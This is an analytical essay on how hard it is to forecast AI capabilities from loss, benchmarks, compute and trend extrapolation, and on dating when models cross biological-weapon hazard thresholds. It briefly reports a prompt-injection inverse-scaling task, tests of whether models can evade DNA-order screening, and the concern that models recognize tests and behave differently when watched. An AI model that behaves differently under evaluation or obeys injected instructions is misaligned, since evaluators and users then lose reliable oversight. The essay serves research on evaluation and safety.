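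The objection does help with forecasting. A developer that measured accuracy per step would see it go from 80% to 90% and could expect the rise in complete answers before it happened. But the same formula magnifies small errors in the forecast. Suppose the forecaster expects 97% accuracy per step, give or take one point. The chance of a fully correct 30-step answer is then anywhere from 29% to 55%. The forecaster also needs to have thought of the task and to know what a correct step looks like. In the reoffending experiment, nobody had thought of the task.

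As Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, errors aren't independent. A model that either understands a problem or doesn't will make errors in clusters. At 80% accuracy per step, it could get the whole answer right far more often than 0.1% of the time, and its progress would look less sudden than in the table. The formula explains well why exact scoring exaggerates jumps, but it doesn't reliably predict the size of any particular jump.

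### Jumps that smooth scoring doesn't remove

Some jumps remain even under a measure that changes gradually, so scoring doesn't explain all of them. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same size from different random seeds (the random numbers that set a model's starting parameters). On some tasks, the models split into a group that learned the task well and a group that failed. The chance of success rose gradually with model size, but any single series of increasingly large models could still improve suddenly, even when the researchers measured loss instead of right and wrong answers. A company that trains a single very large model sees only one outcome, and it can't afford ten runs to estimate the chance of success.

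Baherwani and colleagues looked for jumps during training in the Pythia models, a public family whose developers saved copies throughout training, mostly 1,000 steps apart out of 143,000. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In one task, the model sees the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9. The probability of the right token stayed very small and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The jump came at a different time for each seed, and some of the small models never learned the task. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

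They traced the jumps to attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. Attention consists of many units called heads. Around the time of the jump, one head began to concentrate on the previous token, and another on the matching place in the earlier sequence. To test whether this caused the jump, they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the version of the model saved just after the jump into the version saved just before it. The earlier version then gained most of the ability.

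They also trained a very small model to predict 16 bits, each of which depends on three bits of the input. Its loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped sharply, and they could match the drops to the rules for individual output bits. With only 16 rules, the drops are easy to see. If ordinary text contains many thousands of things to learn, the drops would blur together, as in the example of the 250 skills.

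This is good evidence that some jumps are real, but only for simple skills in models with under a billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether it carries over to harder skills and larger models. They also mostly tested single prompts, which show jumps at their sharpest. The jump comes at slightly different times for different prompts, so an average over many prompts would look more gradual.

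### Why the wrong answers matter

Multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast for a different reason. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families on twelve such benchmarks. A model gets a question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any wrong one. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong option as well as the correct one.

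Take a question about the capital of Australia, with Canberra and Sydney among the options. The probabilities here are invented:

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Loss on the correct answer | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.08 | 2.30 | yes |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.39 | no |
| Large | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.22 | yes |

The medium model has learned that the answer is probably a famous Australian city, which raises the probability of Canberra but raises Sydney's more. It therefore answers Sydney, even though its loss on the correct answer is much lower than the small model's. The large model has learned that the city is Canberra. So the loss improves at every size, while the answer goes from right to wrong and back to right.

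Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that scaling laws for the wrong answers might be possible, which would make these tests more predictable. Finding them would take a lot of work because the wrong options differ from question to question. Averaging over many questions hides some of the noise, but not systematic effects. If a large share of a test's questions contain a tempting wrong answer, mid-sized models can do worse than smaller ones before the largest do better.

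### When bigger models do worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find tasks on which models get worse as they get bigger. Of 99 submissions, 11 won prizes. One winning task asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a typo. Larger models fix the typo more often, and GPT-4 still fixed it in one example. Another redefines a familiar symbol, for instance by setting π to 462, and asks a question that depends on the new definition. In both tasks, larger models probably rely more on patterns from their pretraining text and less on the instructions in the prompt. Other winning tasks involved bad reasoning that the models seemed to copy from people, an easy task that the models could mistake for the real one, or examples that were correct but misleading.

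The scoring-rule objection doesn't explain these results. McKenzie and colleagues measured performance on all the winning tasks by the probability of the right answer, which changes gradually, and performance still got worse.

The direction of a trend can also change. On several of the prize-winning tasks, Google's PaLM models got worse with size at first and then better. On a task called Prompt Injection, which tells the model to ignore any later instructions and then includes one, models got better up to a certain size and then worse. This second pattern is more dangerous in a safety test, because a developer that measured only the smaller models would expect the problem to keep shrinking in larger models, when it would actually grow.

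A contest that collects unusual cases can't show how common they are. To find out, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed an earlier set of experiments on 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Performance improved smoothly enough as loss fell to fit a simple formula on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, it got worse, changed direction, jumped, was very noisy or had no trend.

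The 39% depends partly on how the researchers ran the tests. Scores on the CommonsenseQA question set rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in several ways, including having more answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study seemed to show no trend because all its models had similar losses, but a trend appeared across a wider range of losses. Some of the "unpredictable" tasks might therefore become predictable with better measurement, but a forecaster usually has only one set of results and doesn't know whether a given task is one of them.

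The 46 tasks came from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024). The paper reported a law linking loss to the average score across tasks and left predicting individual task scores to future work. Averaging over tasks has the same effect as averaging over tokens, so the average score can be predictable even when most of the individual scores aren't.

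### Equal loss, similar ability

Loss is much more useful for comparing models than for forecasting what they will be able to do. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models, varying one thing at a time, such as the pretraining text, the type of network, the tokenizer or the model's size. Two models with the same pretraining text and the same loss on it also had closely matching losses on benchmark questions, even when one was a transformer and the other was Mamba, a quite different type of network. Changing the pretraining text substantially shifted the relationship between pretraining loss and benchmark loss.

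These results are about the loss on the correct answer and don't necessarily apply to scores. On ARC-Challenge, a hard set of science questions, Mamba never scored better than guessing, but its loss followed the curve as closely as it did on any other test. So a forecaster can see the loss improve steadily while the score stays flat, and still not know when the score will start to rise.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found a similar link for scores. They compared two transformer designs at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters, trained on the same text. Accuracy on several easy benchmarks followed one common trend against loss for both designs. To get an accurate scaling law, they had to try 256 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, they saw no usable law. Separate estimates of the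 same law agreed near the data but differed widely when extended to much larger models.

If the link holds for large models, it supports Pachocki's proposal. Two models trained on the same text to the same loss would have roughly the same abilities, so a limit on loss would also limit abilities that nobody has thought of, and nobody would need to predict which abilities appear at which loss. But companies do change their training text, and Patel and Han found that better text gave larger gains than better model designs.

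The link also seems to conflict with the seed experiments, in which models of the same size and recipe ended up with different skills. Both can be right if benchmark scores average over many small skills, so that a model that lacks one usually has another. Models with equal loss would then usually have similar general scores but could still differ in one dangerous skill. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) gives another reason for caution, reporting that larger models did better on later tasks than smaller ones with almost the same pretraining loss. However, those models fill in missing words, while current chatbots predict the next token.

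### Forecasting a named ability

Forecasters can do better if they know which ability they are looking for. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on the task itself, to make an ability appear in smaller models. They fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples and fit a curve to estimate the point at which a model would have the ability without fine-tuning. They tested this on four benchmarks where large models had shown sudden gains, including MMLU and a set of school math problems. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models with up to four times the compute would have the ability.

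Forecasting to four times the compute is a short extrapolation compared with the ten-thousandfold one in OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. The method also needs training examples of the task, and all four benchmarks tested tasks that researchers already knew large models could do.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measure partial progress by showing a model an expert-written solution and checking how likely the model finds each step. A model that can't yet solve a problem may already give high probability to the right steps. Using these measures from early in training, they predicted later accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of other methods. The method needs expert solutions, which for the abilities that worry governments would be correct instructions for a cyberattack or a pathogen.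 Writing those instructions is itself hazardous.

Other researchers look inside the model for early signs of new abilities. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) found that one measure of the model's internal representations changed before the model learned each hard task, in all 54 combinations of task, size and seed. The moment of learning typically varied between seeds by 300 to 3,600 training steps. A change in this measure is less useful as a warning if it also happens when no new ability follows.

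Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether an early sign could forecast an ability without false alarms. The ability was induction, or continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, and the sign was an attention head that concentrates on the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The sign appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of training, while a rule based on the training loss gave only 50 steps' notice. The sign never appeared in models that could not learn induction because their language contained no repetition. But when Howe designed a language in which the previous-token head was useful for something else, the sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the model could not learn induction. Adding a second sign, based on the model's behavior, removed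 the false alarms.

The 30 models learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so always guessing step 6,500 would never have been wrong by more than 900 steps. Howe's method improved on this by narrowing the range to about 300 steps, and frozen versions of the rule did well on new configurations, but the original range was already fairly narrow.

Howe does not claim that the method would work on the largest models. The method needs a known early sign, and researchers have found one for induction but not for most of the abilities that worry them. It also needs comparison runs in which the model is blocked from acquiring the ability, while a company usually trains its largest model once. And the warning comes during training, after the company has committed most of the money, so the company can still stop the run or prepare more tests but can't use the warning to decide whether to start.

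## Why models with the same loss get different scores

Most of the comparisons between loss and scores so far involved base models, or models with little post-training. The models that companies sell have had a lot of post-training, and they can also use tools and reason at length before answering. All of this raises test scores without changing the pretraining loss, which the developer measures before post-training begins.

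### How scores rise after pretraining

Reinforcement learning is simplest on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, a checker marks them, and training adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Suppose a base model solves some kind of problem in 3 attempts out of 100. It has the ability, but a user would find it useless for the task. If training makes the successful approach the model's usual one, the success rate might rise to 60%. The recorded pretraining loss stays the same, and if the developer measured the loss again after this stage, it would probably be slightly worse, because the model no longer imitates ordinary text so closely.

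Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, write out intermediate steps before they answer. This gives them more computation per question and a chance to notice their mistakes. In the earlier example of a 30-step answer, 95% accuracy per step gave a 21% chance of getting every step right. If the model corrects four out of five of its mistakes, its accuracy per step rises to 99% and the chance of a fully correct answer to 74%. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki accepts that this kind of reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity. Loss measures how well the model predicts the next token of somebody else's text when it can't write notes first.

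Tools can make up for an ability the model lacks. A model that almost never multiplies two 12-digit numbers correctly unaided can do so by writing and running one line of code. Repeated attempts also help, as long as something can pick out the attempt that worked. At a 10% success rate, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success.

That condition explains why post-training raises some scores much more than others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where nobody can quickly check success. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*,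 found a similar split when they compared base models with post-trained ones. Base models scored close to the best post-trained models with the same pretraining compute on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, but far below them on difficult mathematics and following instructions.

### Putting many tests on one scale

A single benchmark is a poor measure of the total gain, partly because the best models soon get nearly everything on it right. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The newsletter puts the practical maximum at about 93% because some questions contain errors. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, the two models are about eight points apart.

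The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who took different exams. Each model gets an ability and each benchmark gets a difficulty, both on the same scale. The model's expected score depends on the gap between them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

The number s describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Here are the expected scores on two invented benchmarks, both with s = 0.2:

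| Model's ability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 130) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 88% |

Epoch uses a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and values of s that best reproduce all the known scores. In the example, a model that has only taken the easy benchmark and scored 88% must have an ability of about 140, so it should score about 12% on the hard one. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, a main advantage of the method is that it can rate models that have never taken the same tests.

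Epoch set the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more able than one at 130. Differences are easier to interpret, because 20 points is the gap between those two models. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, so a model that is very good at code and mediocre at biology gets a score somewhere in between.

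Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI, the AECI. According to another *Epoch AI* explainer, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few results link the internal and public tests, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic tests Claude in its best internal configuration but tests OpenAI's models as released to the public, which probably favors Claude.

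### Kaplan's comparison

The first drawback Kaplan gives is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. His evidence is a set of models with almost equal losses but clearly different scores. The losses and AECI scores below are from 机器之心's account of his figures. The last column gives Epoch's public scores and error ranges for the same models.

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | AECI | Epoch's public ECI |
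|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Oct 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |

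The losses are comparable only within each company. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.002 and the AECI rose by 22 points, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit set between their losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

Epoch's scores suggest that the pattern isn't specific to Anthropic's index. The error ranges for o3 and GPT-4.5 don't overlap, and neither do those for GPT-4o and o1. The Claude comparison is weaker because 3.6 Sonnet's range includes 3.5 Sonnet's score, but 3.7 Sonnet is clearly above 130. It was the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering. From June 2024 to February 2025, the Sonnet models gained 10.5 points on the AECI, or about 16 a year, with no change in loss.

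Over a longer period, models with similar losses differ even more in ability. Mowshowitz attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, but Epoch scored them at 125.8 and 152.0. Some of that 26-point difference may come from pretraining gains hidden by the change of tokenizer, but only a large hidden gain would explain much of it.

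In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell much further than before, but its models' scores rose more slowly. Loss fell from 0.902 for o3 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, about 70 times as far as it fell between GPT-4o and o3. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on the AECI, 27 points above o3. That gain took 19 months, a rate of 17 points a year, compared with 24 points a year between GPT-4o and o3. According to 机器之心, METR also noticed that ECI scores didn't start rising faster to match the faster fall in loss.

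### How much the base model contributes

Pachocki could accept every number in that table, because he argues that the other methods mostly "harness" the intelligence that pretraining produces, so tracking loss tracks the source of the gains. OpenAI researchers have thought this way for some time. In a discussion of GPT-4.5 quoted in the online notes *GPT 4.5*, one of them said "lower test loss means greater intelligence", and they joked that a model is its "monorepo loss", meaning its loss on the company's own code.

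The base model probably matters for reinforcement learning because the training can only reward successes that the model produces. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. If it solves the problem once in a million, the chance is 0.1%. For problems with many steps, a slightly better base model also produces far more successes. A model with 80% accuracy per step completes a 30-step problem about once in 800 attempts, while one with 90% accuracy completes it about once in 24.

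Kaplan's table also has some evidence for Pachocki's view. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was a reasoning model, so the ten AECI points between them roughly measure what better pretraining contributed. 机器之心 also reports that OpenAI found that models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning as the loss falls. Pachocki credits the first groundbreaking results in mathematics to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

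Among recent Claude models, loss and ability are closely related. 机器之心 gives both figures for seven models from 2026, from Fable 5 (loss 0.250, AECI 169.9) to Anthropic's internal model of November (0.225 and 186.3). A linear fit to all seven explains about 90% of the variation in AECI, with a gain of about 5.6 points for each 0.01 drop in loss. However, an internal model from August had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower.

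That line is much less useful for other years. Extended back to a loss of 0.279, it gives a score of about 155, which is 15 to 25 points above the scores of the three Sonnet models from 2024 and early 2025. The most likely reason is that post-training now produces a more capable model from a base model of the same quality. The newer models had both better pretraining and better post-training, so the line for 2026 combines the effects of the two.

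To separate them, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used models that anybody can download. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the loss of each one's base model, corrected for differences in tokenizers. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from that loss and its release date:

ECI ≈ constant − a × loss + 6.9 × years

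The formula explained 90% of the variation. At a fixed loss, newer models gained 6.9 points a year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress (range 35% to 75%) came from something other than a lower loss.

Ivanov also repeated the measurement on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and the main result barely changed. This somewhat supports OpenAI's choice to test only on code, though Ivanov used different models.

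The release date in the formula stands for everything that improved with time, including reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and training aimed at popular benchmarks. The formula also assumes that post-training adds the same number of points to a weak base model as to a strong one. If Pachocki is right, it should add more to the strong one. A company could test this by putting several base models with different losses through identical post-training, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have the models to do so. Ivanov is unsure whether his figure applies to their models at all, but it's the best available estimate. It implies that loss accounts for roughly half of recent progress, which falls between the two companies' emphases.

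### Extending the trend in scores

If loss explains only half of the progress, a forecaster might do better to ignore it and extend the trend in scores. This method requires no information about training, and it has worked fairly well for the ECI. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Ivanov cites a higher Epoch estimate of 16.6.

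Epoch scored Gemini 3 Pro, the leading model in November 2025, at 154. Adding a year's growth at those two rates gives 168 or 171. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, a record and more than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. That is six points above the lower forecast. At 14 points a year, the model arrived about five months early. This check is approximate because Epoch recalculates its scores as it adds benchmarks.

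The same method would have failed badly in early 2024. Epoch found that the best ECI score began growing 90% faster in April 2024. If it grew about 15 points a year afterwards, it grew about 8 a year before. A forecast that extended the old line for two years would have been 14 points too low by April 2026, almost the gap between GPT-4o and o1 on the AECI.

Epoch notes that the break roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which is the obvious explanation. The fitted break falls in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, but few models set a new record in any given year, so that date could easily be off by several months. A forecaster watching the scores in the summer of 2024 could not have known that the trend had changed.

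METR uses a different scale, the time horizon. It gives AI agents a large set of tasks and measures how long the same tasks take people. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half of the time. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. Newsroom America gives a more recent figure of four months. A model with a one-hour horizon would reach about 11 hours after two years at the slower rate, and 64 hours at the faster one.

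Epoch also found an acceleration on this scale, of 40% in October 2024. Both measures show an acceleration in 2024, but at different times and of different sizes. Some of the difference is noise, and some comes from the scales. Neither an ECI point nor a doubling of task length is a natural unit of ability, so a steady rise on one scale can look like an acceleration on another.

METR published its latest update on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. They report that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. In one test, models designed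 new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. The straight line on METR's chart is therefore a forecast about tasks with checkable answers and a much weaker guide to other tasks. A forecaster who extends it needs to decide which kind of task the question concerns.

### One speed-up at each company

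METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen faster since October 2025, and tentatively attributed the acceleration mostly to AI assistance with research (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist offers another interpretation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On this account, the general acceleration of 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI, which then overtook its rivals and set the pace. Anthropic did not speed up that year, but it sped up by about the same amount in late 2025 and then took the lead. Each company doubled its pace once, at a different time. If the whole field had doubled its pace twice, it would now be moving at four times its original pace, and it isn't. Both companies' accelerations plausibly had the same cause, the move to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning,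 which Anthropic made later.

Epoch's scores fit the timing well. Claude models gained about 12 points a year from Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3 Opus (February 2024), about 13 a year from then until Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), and 24 over the next year, up to Fable 5.2.

The cause of the speed-up is less clear. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's date for the speed-up. nostalgebraist could plausibly reply that the first reasoning model was only a small start, since it takes time to build thousands of training problems. But reinforcement learning doesn't change the pretraining loss, and Anthropic's loss also improved, from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, so at least some of the gain must have another source. METR also had access to internal evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, much of it still confidential.

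The two explanations lead to different predictions. If late reinforcement learning was the cause, Anthropic's scores have moved to a steeper line and should stay near it until something else changes. If AI assistance was the cause, better models should speed up the research further and the line should keep getting steeper. Both explanations fit the scores up to November 2026, so extrapolating from those scores can't show which is right.

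### Forecasting scores from a compute budget

An ordinary scaling law is fitted to models that one team trained for the purpose with a fixed recipe, while an observational scaling law is fitted to models that other people have already released. Researchers gather the released models' test scores, estimate how much compute each one used and look for a pattern. This is much cheaper, and it covers the post-training methods that developers use in practice. But the models differ in many ways at once, so the pattern may reflect other things that well-funded developers do, as well as the effect of compute.

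Zhang and colleagues used this method in February 2026 on about 7,000 models and six benchmarks. The scores of models with equal compute vary widely, so they looked for the attainable score, a level that only about 2% of models at a given amount of pretraining compute exceed. They fitted an S-shaped curve for each benchmark:

attainable score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log₁₀ C)))

C is the base model's pretraining compute, y₀ is the curve's lowest level, L is how far it rises, and a and b determine where it rises and how steeply. With 10^24 operations, the attainable score is 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems, and 42% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

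They then fitted the curves to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models above the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. The curves failed mainly on mathematics, where newer models kept scoring above the old curve with the same compute. The mathematics problems have short answers that a computer can check, so one would expect reinforcement learning to have the greatest effect there.

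The attainable score after post-training also rose much more consistently with compute than the scores of base models, where a model with more compute sometimes scored lower than one with less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts the base model's score. This fits quite well with Pachocki's view that pretraining provides the ability and later methods bring it out.

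The method is less powerful than the stable curves suggest. The S-shaped curve was off by 2.2 percentage points on average, measured by the share of models above the line. A rule that ignored compute and predicted the same attainable score for every model was off by 3.6. The researchers used openly available models, and they tested new ones only within the range of compute that the older ones had covered, so the results don't show how a larger model would score. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks better algorithms have made compute a far worse guide to ability than loss is, and that a company could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations.

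### How earlier forecasts turned out

The score on a single benchmark is harder to forecast than an index because an S-shaped curve relates ability to scores, and in the middle of that curve a small difference in ability makes a big difference to the score. On the hard benchmark invented above, a model with an ability of 140 should score 12%. If its ability turns out to be 150, it scores 50%, even though those ten points are less than nine months of growth at 14 points a year.

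Pimpale and colleagues published dated forecasts for AI agents in February 2025, which can now be compared with what happened. They used a model's release date to predict its ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They then used that ranking to predict the model's benchmark scores. They forecast that at the start of 2026, agents with little elicitation would fix 54% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and the best agents, with carefully built tools and prompts, would fix 87%.

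Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast for the best agents was slightly too high. The lower forecast was much too low, because the same model fixed about 74% with a deliberately simple agent. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored recent gains from longer reasoning and might be too conservative, but it was too conservative only for simple agents.

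Elicitation was expected to add 33 percentage points, but by the end of 2025 it added about 7. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning had taught the models to do much of what elaborate tools and prompts had done for them. The trend in release dates predicted fairly well what the best agents could do, but not how much work it would take to get there, which matters because most people have cheap, simple agents.

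## Why the crossing of a hazard threshold is hard to date

A forecaster who predicted every benchmark score correctly would still not know when a model will first cross a hazard threshold, because developers define these thresholds in words. Somebody has to decide which test results meet the description, and two careful people can disagree by a year about when the crossing happened.

### What the thresholds require

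Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns weapons that already exist. According to the online notes *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. Anthropic sees the need for rare expert talent as the main obstacle to developing them, and describes CB-2 as the point at which a model could functionally replace that talent.

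OpenAI's equivalent document, the Preparedness Framework, also has two levels. In the April 2025 version, a model counts as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could do with 2021 tools. It counts as "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it could carry out the whole process itself once connected to laboratory equipment.

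Neither "significantly" nor "meaningful" specifies a number. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 would succeed without a model and two in 1,000 with it. The model doubles the success rate but adds only one success per 1,000 attempts. Raising the rate from 10% to 20% would also double it, but would add 100 successes per 1,000 attempts. People could reasonably disagree about whether the first increase is significant.

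When a model crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline. If each year's best model made success 1.4 times as likely as the previous year's did, a developer that compared each model only with the one before would see a modest increase every year, even though success would become 3.8 times as likely over four years. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed baseline of 2021.

Companies also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes updated thresholds for novel weapons and the automation of AI research, so anyone who had forecast a crossing date under the old wording had to redo the forecast.

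### How a test result becomes a verdict

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the tests the company used in place of a real attempt to make a weapon. Some were written questions about biological weapons and virology. Others were short computational biology tasks, or checks of whether the model could get around the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. In a trial, people planned on paper how to acquire a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. In red-teaming, experts questioned the model and judged how useful it would be to an attacker.

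Choosing these tests already takes judgement. A model that answers virology questions better than virologists may or may not be able to teach a beginner to keep cells alive. Evaluators have to guess how much practical help a high written score implies, and they have no record of weapons made with AI help to check the guess against.

Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities. In one automated test, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a graphics processor, two hours of tool use and a million tokens to design RNA sequences. A million tokens cost about $50 at the public price of its sister model, Fable 5.1. That is far less than two or three hours of an expert's time, and a determined group could easily spend more. A mediocre score might therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the budget was too small. A model may also behave differently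 if it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists this as a limitation of its analysis of misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend), and acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

Trials with people match the wording of the threshold more closely, because they measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, participants with Opus 4 wrote plans that scored about 2.5 times as high as those of participants with only the internet. But the graders were scoring written plans, so someone had to judge how much the higher scores would matter in a laboratory.

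The evidence on the higher threshold, CB-2, depends even more on opinion. The verdict that Mythos 5.1 fell short of it relied heavily on experts who found the model weak in strategic judgement, original ideas and judging how confident to be. There may have been fewer than ten of these experts, and only three assessed how much the model would help with chemical weapons.

A company also has to decide what to do when it isn't sure whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help described in its threshold at the time, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards that the threshold called for. In September 2026, it judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, held that judgement "with some uncertainty", and kept its existing biological safeguards. If Anthropic had applied the 2025 rule to CB-2, the same uncertainty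 might have counted as a crossing. The verdict therefore depends on whether the company requires evidence that a model has crossed the threshold or evidence that it hasn't, and trends in scores can't predict a change in that requirement.

### Written answers and laboratory work

The best public evidence on how far written skill carries over into practice comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet without AI tools, and one group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using such models before they knew their group.

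The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Staff gave them safety training and goals, such as keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, but no instructions. They had to work out the method and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Together, the five tasks modelled how a scientist would build a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they produced isn't known to cause disease. The staff who marked the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

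The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference well within what chance could produce.

The other results look better for the models:

| Measure | With AI models | Internet only |
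|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

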